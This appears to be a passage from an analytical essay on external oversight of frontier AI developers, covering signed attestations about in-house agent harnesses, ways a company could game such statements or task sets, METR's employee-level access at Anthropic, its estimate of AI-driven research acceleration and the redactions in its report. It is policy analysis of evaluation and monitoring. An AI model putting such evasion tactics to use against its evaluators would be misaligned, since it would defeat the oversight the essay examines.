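Even a perfect attestation system would show only what the developer ran. A signed score of 42 percent proves that one harness reached 42 percent, but another harness on another machine could still reach 60 percent. The test statement covers every agent in regular use, so signed results cannot prove it unless the outsider also has a complete list of those agents.

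Attestation could help produce that list. If every computer that ran a model inside the company logged the fingerprint of the harness calling it, an auditor could see which harnesses staff used and how much. The auditor would still have to test the important ones and look for computers the company had left out. At Level 4, Brundage and colleagues envision hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams for this kind of work, which they considered infeasible in January 2026.

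### Who would notice a false statement

The people who know that an in-house harness is stronger may never see the attestation. An engineer might know that a new memory system lets the agent solve far more tasks, while the safety team knows only the published score and the officer who signs knows only what the safety team reported. The company would then have signed a false attestation even though nobody lied.

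A developer could reduce this risk by circulating the exact statement before signing it. Each team that maintains a harness would give its best score on the task set or say it had not run the test. Staff can only do this if they can read the wording. OpenAI's employees could compare the published summary of the GPT-5 answers with what they knew, but those without access to the full checklist could not check its exact wording.

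Nicholas Carlini prompted a correction to Claude Opus 4.5's CORE-Bench score that made his company's model look better. An engineer who reports that a model is closer to a danger threshold has no such incentive and may annoy colleagues. Brundage and colleagues suggest protected channels for whistleblowers and rewards for exposing unaccounted-for computing power. A reward would also work for the test statement, because an employee could disprove it with one valid, repeatable run above the limit.

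### What counts as regular internal use

A company could classify its agents in ways that keep the statement technically true. It might call the strongest one a prototype even though its best researchers use it every day. It might rename the agent every week, so that no named version is in use for long. Or it might test only a weak standard harness while letting researchers add their own tools to it.

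A definition based on recorded use would be harder to evade. It could include any configuration that had used more than a fixed amount of model time in the previous 30 days, counting small variations as one configuration. A percentage would be a bad threshold at a large developer, because one percent of the roughly 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main platform is 300, enough for a serious research project. The definition should also include any harness that a team considers its best for the relevant work, even if only two people use it.

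The developer could also use the task set to make a weaker harness appear to match its in-house agent. It could tune the reported harness to those tasks, so that the two perform equally well on them but not on real research. Or it could choose tasks for which the in-house tools are useless. An outsider should therefore help select the tasks and keep some of them secret until the test.

Enforcing a definition based on use requires what Brundage and colleagues call compute accounting, or systematic records of what the company used its computing power for. They warn that this is technically difficult and that auditors at the lower levels will probably have to take the company's word for it.

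### How quickly a true statement goes out of date

Because the test statement has a date, later changes cannot make it false, but they can make it useless as a guide to the present. If the in-house harness keeps improving while the reported one stays fixed, the time until the gap reaches the limit is

(X − current gap) / rate of improvement.

With X = 15, a gap of 12 points and an improvement of half a point a week, the statement would remain accurate for six weeks. Improvement is rarely so steady, and a change like the one that added 25 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 could use up the three-point margin in a day.

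The model can change as well. During the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, OpenAI told METR on 11 November to treat a particular version as final, then said the next day that a bug might have affected it and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR had received the main checklist answers on 10 November, before either message. An attestation should therefore identify the exact model version, so that readers can tell whether it still applies after a correction.

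Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", in which an assurance lists the conditions it depends on and loses its status when one of them changes materially. They acknowledge that there is no agreement yet on what counts as a material change in AI. A fingerprint is too sensitive to settle the question by itself, because it changes as completely when a developer corrects a spelling mistake in a prompt as when they add a new memory system. A developer could instead run a short version of the paired test automatically after each change. If the gap came within a few points of X, the developer would withdraw the statement until it had repeated the full test.

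## What changes when evaluators are let inside?

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had access to its systems much like that of its own staff. Evaluators with this access can try an in-house agent themselves instead of relying on a signed statement about it. Three weeks later, METR published the results of a separate project, for which Anthropic had given it access to internal data on the pace of the company's research. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving somewhat faster than the company's public documents suggested.

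### The terms of METR's access

UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in a September essay that AI companies bring outside evaluators into their laboratories. The METR team received work laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. The company compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors at the largest banks.

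Anthropic describes the METR team's access as roughly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, which may be narrower than its engineers' access. If a research group keeps its best harness to itself, the risk assessment teams may not have it, and then neither would METR. But evaluators who work in the building can find out from engineers which agent is strongest and ask to try it.

Accounts differ slightly on what stays confidential. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists nearly the same categories, but as material Anthropic can remove from METR's reports, and it includes only "certain" details of architecture. METR may therefore be unable to see some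 of this material, or may see it but be unable to publish it. Neither account mentions harnesses, and "model architecture" normally means the design of the neural network, not the software around it.

METR's access is the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing for outside evaluators. (The tiers are separate from the Access Levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed for testing before release.)

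| | First tier | Second tier | Third tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Enough for a narrow investigation | More information | Close to an employee's |
| Publication | Needs Anthropic's approval | Needs no approval, but Anthropic can require redactions | Similar to the second tier |
| Can the evaluator dispute redactions publicly? | Not stated | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluator | SecureBio | None named | METR |

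SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. For now, a favourable review from SecureBio is weaker evidence than one from METR, because Anthropic could stop SecureBio from publishing an unfavourable one.

On 14 October, the day before the announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's terms largely meet the last of these proposals. METR can describe what Anthropic has removed and say whether it agrees with the removals, as long as it does not reveal the removed information. Anthropic has also given up the general veto it held over METR's review of the February Risk Report.

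The terms match METR's other two proposals less clearly. Staff may talk freely to METR, but they can't be sure that their managers won't learn what they said, and a private interview is meant to give them that assurance. METR needs no approval to publish, but Anthropic could delay a report by taking a long time over redactions, unless the two have agreed on a deadline.

Anthropic seems to have moved towards METR's position during the negotiations. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks then told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open. Another person said the main difficulty was information that a company regards as crucial intellectual property but evaluators need to judge risk. The design of an in-house harness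 could easily be that kind of information.

### How METR measured the pace of research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports the separate project, which ran from 12 August to 29 October. Its main question was how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of the data it used, which included:

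- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks, graded answers and what the agents spent on those tasks
- records of how efficiently Anthropic trains its models, and of the computing power it uses
- staff numbers, and which people had contributed to which advances
- the amount of code that teams produced, and how much they thought AI had helped them
- spending on agents over time, and documents about research that agents had done on their own
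- about 15 interviews with key staff, on topics agreed in advance that excluded the most sensitive ones

METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers who, it believes, know the most about this subject at the company. They collected data, did some of the analysis and met the METR team often. This helped METR understand the records, but it also gave two employees a large influence over what METR saw. METR acknowledges that its "pipeline of information was relatively narrow", as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic also refused a small number of METR's requests for data.

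METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the models' scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement is similar but less certain. Most of the staff on the project thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

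METR is confident that the increase did not come from faster growth in training compute. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI use but considers this estimate very uncertain. Anthropic told METR that AI helps mainly by assisting researchers, not by making fully autonomous contributions. METR saw some signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

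Staff gave a much higher figure for their own work. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because a gain in one person's productivity does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Anyone who saw only the polls would have greatly overestimated the acceleration.

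The project changed some of the evaluators' minds. METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, since returns to research tend to diminish and progress depends heavily on computing power. thezvi was less surprised, because developers' public statements had already suggested one. He notes that the system card for Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in September.

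METR also looked for bottlenecks that might prevent further progress over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or computing power. It found no evidence of significant ones, but it is not confident in this result because its understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information. If METR had stopped after three weeks, the time it had for GPT-5, it might have published a view it later abandoned.

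The estimate of 1.9 could be too high. The index focuses on tasks whose answers are easy to check, Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, and causes other than AI may have contributed more than METR thinks. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently and the index has sometimes understated growth in the models' real-world impact. Better in-house harnesses could explain that understatement if the benchmark harness stayed the same, but so could other improvements in how people use the models.

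### What the unreleased models changed

METR could include models that Anthropic had built but not released. One dated from 2022, and three were recent. Training finished in July for Model 2, in August–September for Model 3 and in September–October for Model 4. Anthropic supplied these names for the project and uses different ones internally.

Outsiders had already learned a little about what is apparently the same Model 2 from the August Risk Report. thezvi reports that it scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview and 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. His possible explanations for why Anthropic kept it in-house are that the company specialised it for internal tasks, judged it too dangerous to release, or worried that it would speed up other developers.

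The system card for Haiku 5.5 had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR explained that its own figure was higher because it included the newer, unreleased models. The effect of leaving out a model is easiest to calculate with two points on a graph. Suppose the index rose by *r* points a year before the pace changed. If the best unreleased model is *L* points ahead of the best public one *t* years after the change, an outsider who sees only the public model will underestimate the acceleration by

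*L*/(*rt*).

With *r* = 10, *L* = 2 and *t* = 1, the error is 0.2, the same as the difference between 1.9 and 1.7. If the pace had changed only six months earlier, the error would be 0.4. Hidden models therefore distort the estimate most just after progress speeds up, when a warning would be most useful. (These inputs are invented, and METR's estimate draws on more than two models.)

The two published estimates are statistically compatible, since 1.7 lies well inside METR's interval. The unreleased models changed the explanation more than the estimate. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at the public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. The difference matters for forecasting because a lasting acceleration would bring dangerous abilities sooner than a single jump followed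 by progress at the old pace.

In this case, outsiders reached a different conclusion because a company had kept systems in-house, and there is a figure for part of the difference. That figure measures the effect of hidden models, not hidden harnesses. Readers also can't apply it to OpenAI or Google, because METR's assessment covered only Anthropic.

### Whether METR compared harnesses

Readers can't infer Anthropic's harness gap from the estimate of 1.9. If Anthropic tested all its models in one fixed harness, the index would miss any improvement in its in-house harnesses. If it adopted better harnesses over time, some of the measured acceleration would come from them. Either way, a reader would need to know which harness produced each score to separate the two effects.

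In its data summary, METR does not mention a comparison between an in-house harness and one from a published evaluation. Anthropic redacted the detailed description of the data, so METR may still have seen one.

Two items on the list would help with the budget part of the problem. METR saw what agents had spent on benchmark tasks and how Anthropic's total spending on agents had changed. If agents usually spent far more on a task in daily work than in a benchmark, an evaluator would have reason to repeat the benchmark with a higher limit. The difference may be very large. thezvi quotes the AI policy commentator Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as the public does, though this is only a loose estimate.

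The METR staff now working inside Anthropic should be able to run a paired test themselves. The result would be two scores and the test conditions, which do not obviously fall into any category that Anthropic can redact.

### What readers lost to the redactions

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. In the public version, Anthropic left METR's main conclusions about risk intact but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had much wider powers to redact that report than it has under the embedding.

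| | Assessment of research speed | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Main sources | Data supplied by Anthropic, and about 15 interviews | Internal tools and systems, and everyday contact with staff |
| What Anthropic can redact | Any non-public information | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture |
| What METR can tell readers about redactions | Whether Anthropic made any, and whether findings depended on them | What kind of information Anthropic removed, and whether METR thinks it was justified |

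METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. It found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what they covered.

METR acknowledges that much of the missing evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it. Readers cannot weigh this evidence themselves or compare it with evidence from elsewhere, so METR says they have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". According to thezvi, the redactions also cover the analysis of bottlenecks. METR changed its mind about that subject several times, so a second opinion would have been particularly valuable.

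Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he justifies the redactions by saying that the details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He thinks Anthropic made the right decision but says it is still weighing the benefits and drawbacks.

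His second reason is a good reason for withholding methods. If a new training technique had doubled the pace of research, describing it could help every competitor. It is a weaker reason for withholding measurements that do not reveal how Anthropic achieved a result, such as the size of a harness gap. Both reasons support the same redactions, so outsiders cannot tell how much each one influenced the company. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which gave it another reason to be careful about its secrets.

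A government could read the full report without showing it to competitors. thezvi wants the US Congress to do this, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic. Legislators would need technical advisers to interpret the evidence, because the specialists who gathered it were unsure what it meant. But legislators could at least check whether the redacted parts supported METR's conclusions.

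If METR's embedded staff wrote a similar report, Anthropic would find it harder to justify the same redactions. Figures for spending on agents or training efficiency are not customer data or legal advice, and most would not reveal a model's architecture. But that depends on Anthropic interpreting the categories narrowly, and CNA's wording ("such as") suggests its list may be incomplete.

### Two versions of the August Risk Report

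METR also reviewed the part of Anthropic's August Risk Report on automated research, reading both the public version and a private one. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI had made research inside the company significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Boston 25 News, 2026) reports METR's conclusion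 that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, but it was misleading because it gave only the side of the threshold the estimate fell on and left out how close it was and how uncertain Anthropic was. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR (2026) had also found the evidence in the February report too weak to support its conclusion.

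The correction also came late. The August report covered events up to 15 July, and METR's review appeared about 16 weeks after that date, on 5 November. By then Anthropic had finished training Models 3 and 4. Evaluators working inside the company could raise such a problem while staff are still drafting a report, which would help readers more than a correction the following quarter.

### Independence, staffing and other developers

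Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, which experts quoted by NDTV see as a threat to independence. METR is funded by donations, which gives it some protection from financial pressure. In August, it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. But it still depends on the goodwill of AI companies, because they give it access and let it use their models for free, including for its own research and engineering. METR's published criticism of Anthropic's reports is evidence that this dependence has not silenced it so far.

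Accenture, a consulting company, has a more direct conflict of interest. In September, Anthropic named it an embedded evaluator, with Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leading the work. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the work will include attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. The two companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Accenture will also do similar work for other developers.

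Accenture also makes money by helping other businesses use Claude. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced that about 30,000 Accenture employees would receive training on Claude and that the two companies would sell joint products to regulated industries, according to iTnews' *Accenture to train 30,000 staff on Anthropic's Claude*. Accenture had announced a similar deal with OpenAI a week earlier. Accenture might lose sales if its evaluators found a problem that delayed a new model. But tens of thousands of its developers were due to use Claude Code, so it should have people who can tell how an in-house agent differs from the commercial one.

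When Anthropic announced the partnership, it said embedded evaluators would have access "comparable to an employee's". By mid-October, METR was the only evaluator with such access. Anthropic said its other partnerships were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

Six people can also examine only a small part of what happens at Anthropic. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the comparison with bank supervision counts against the company, because large banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of experience. He expects the METR team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents, and regards the arrangement as a pilot. Anthropic's main platform had about 30,000 agents at work at any time in August,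 or 5,000 for each member of the team, which supports his view.

Measuring a harness gap takes much less work than watching all those agents. But six people still could not repeat a paired test for every dangerous capability after every major change, so they would have to focus on the claims with the smallest margins.

OpenAI has promised to introduce a similar approach, according to UA.News, and both companies have signed the White House accord on external auditing. How useful OpenAI's plan is for judging harnesses will depend on whether evaluators can use the researchers' own agents and whether they can publish an unfavourable comparison. Reuters reported in October that OpenAI wanted significant control over publication, so evaluators may not be free to publish one.

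On 5 November, McCandlish said Anthropic would also publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", covering how fast its research is progressing and where it stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main safety policy. Anthropic appears not to have published it by early December 2026. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration", based on her own reading of the policy and METR's assessment.
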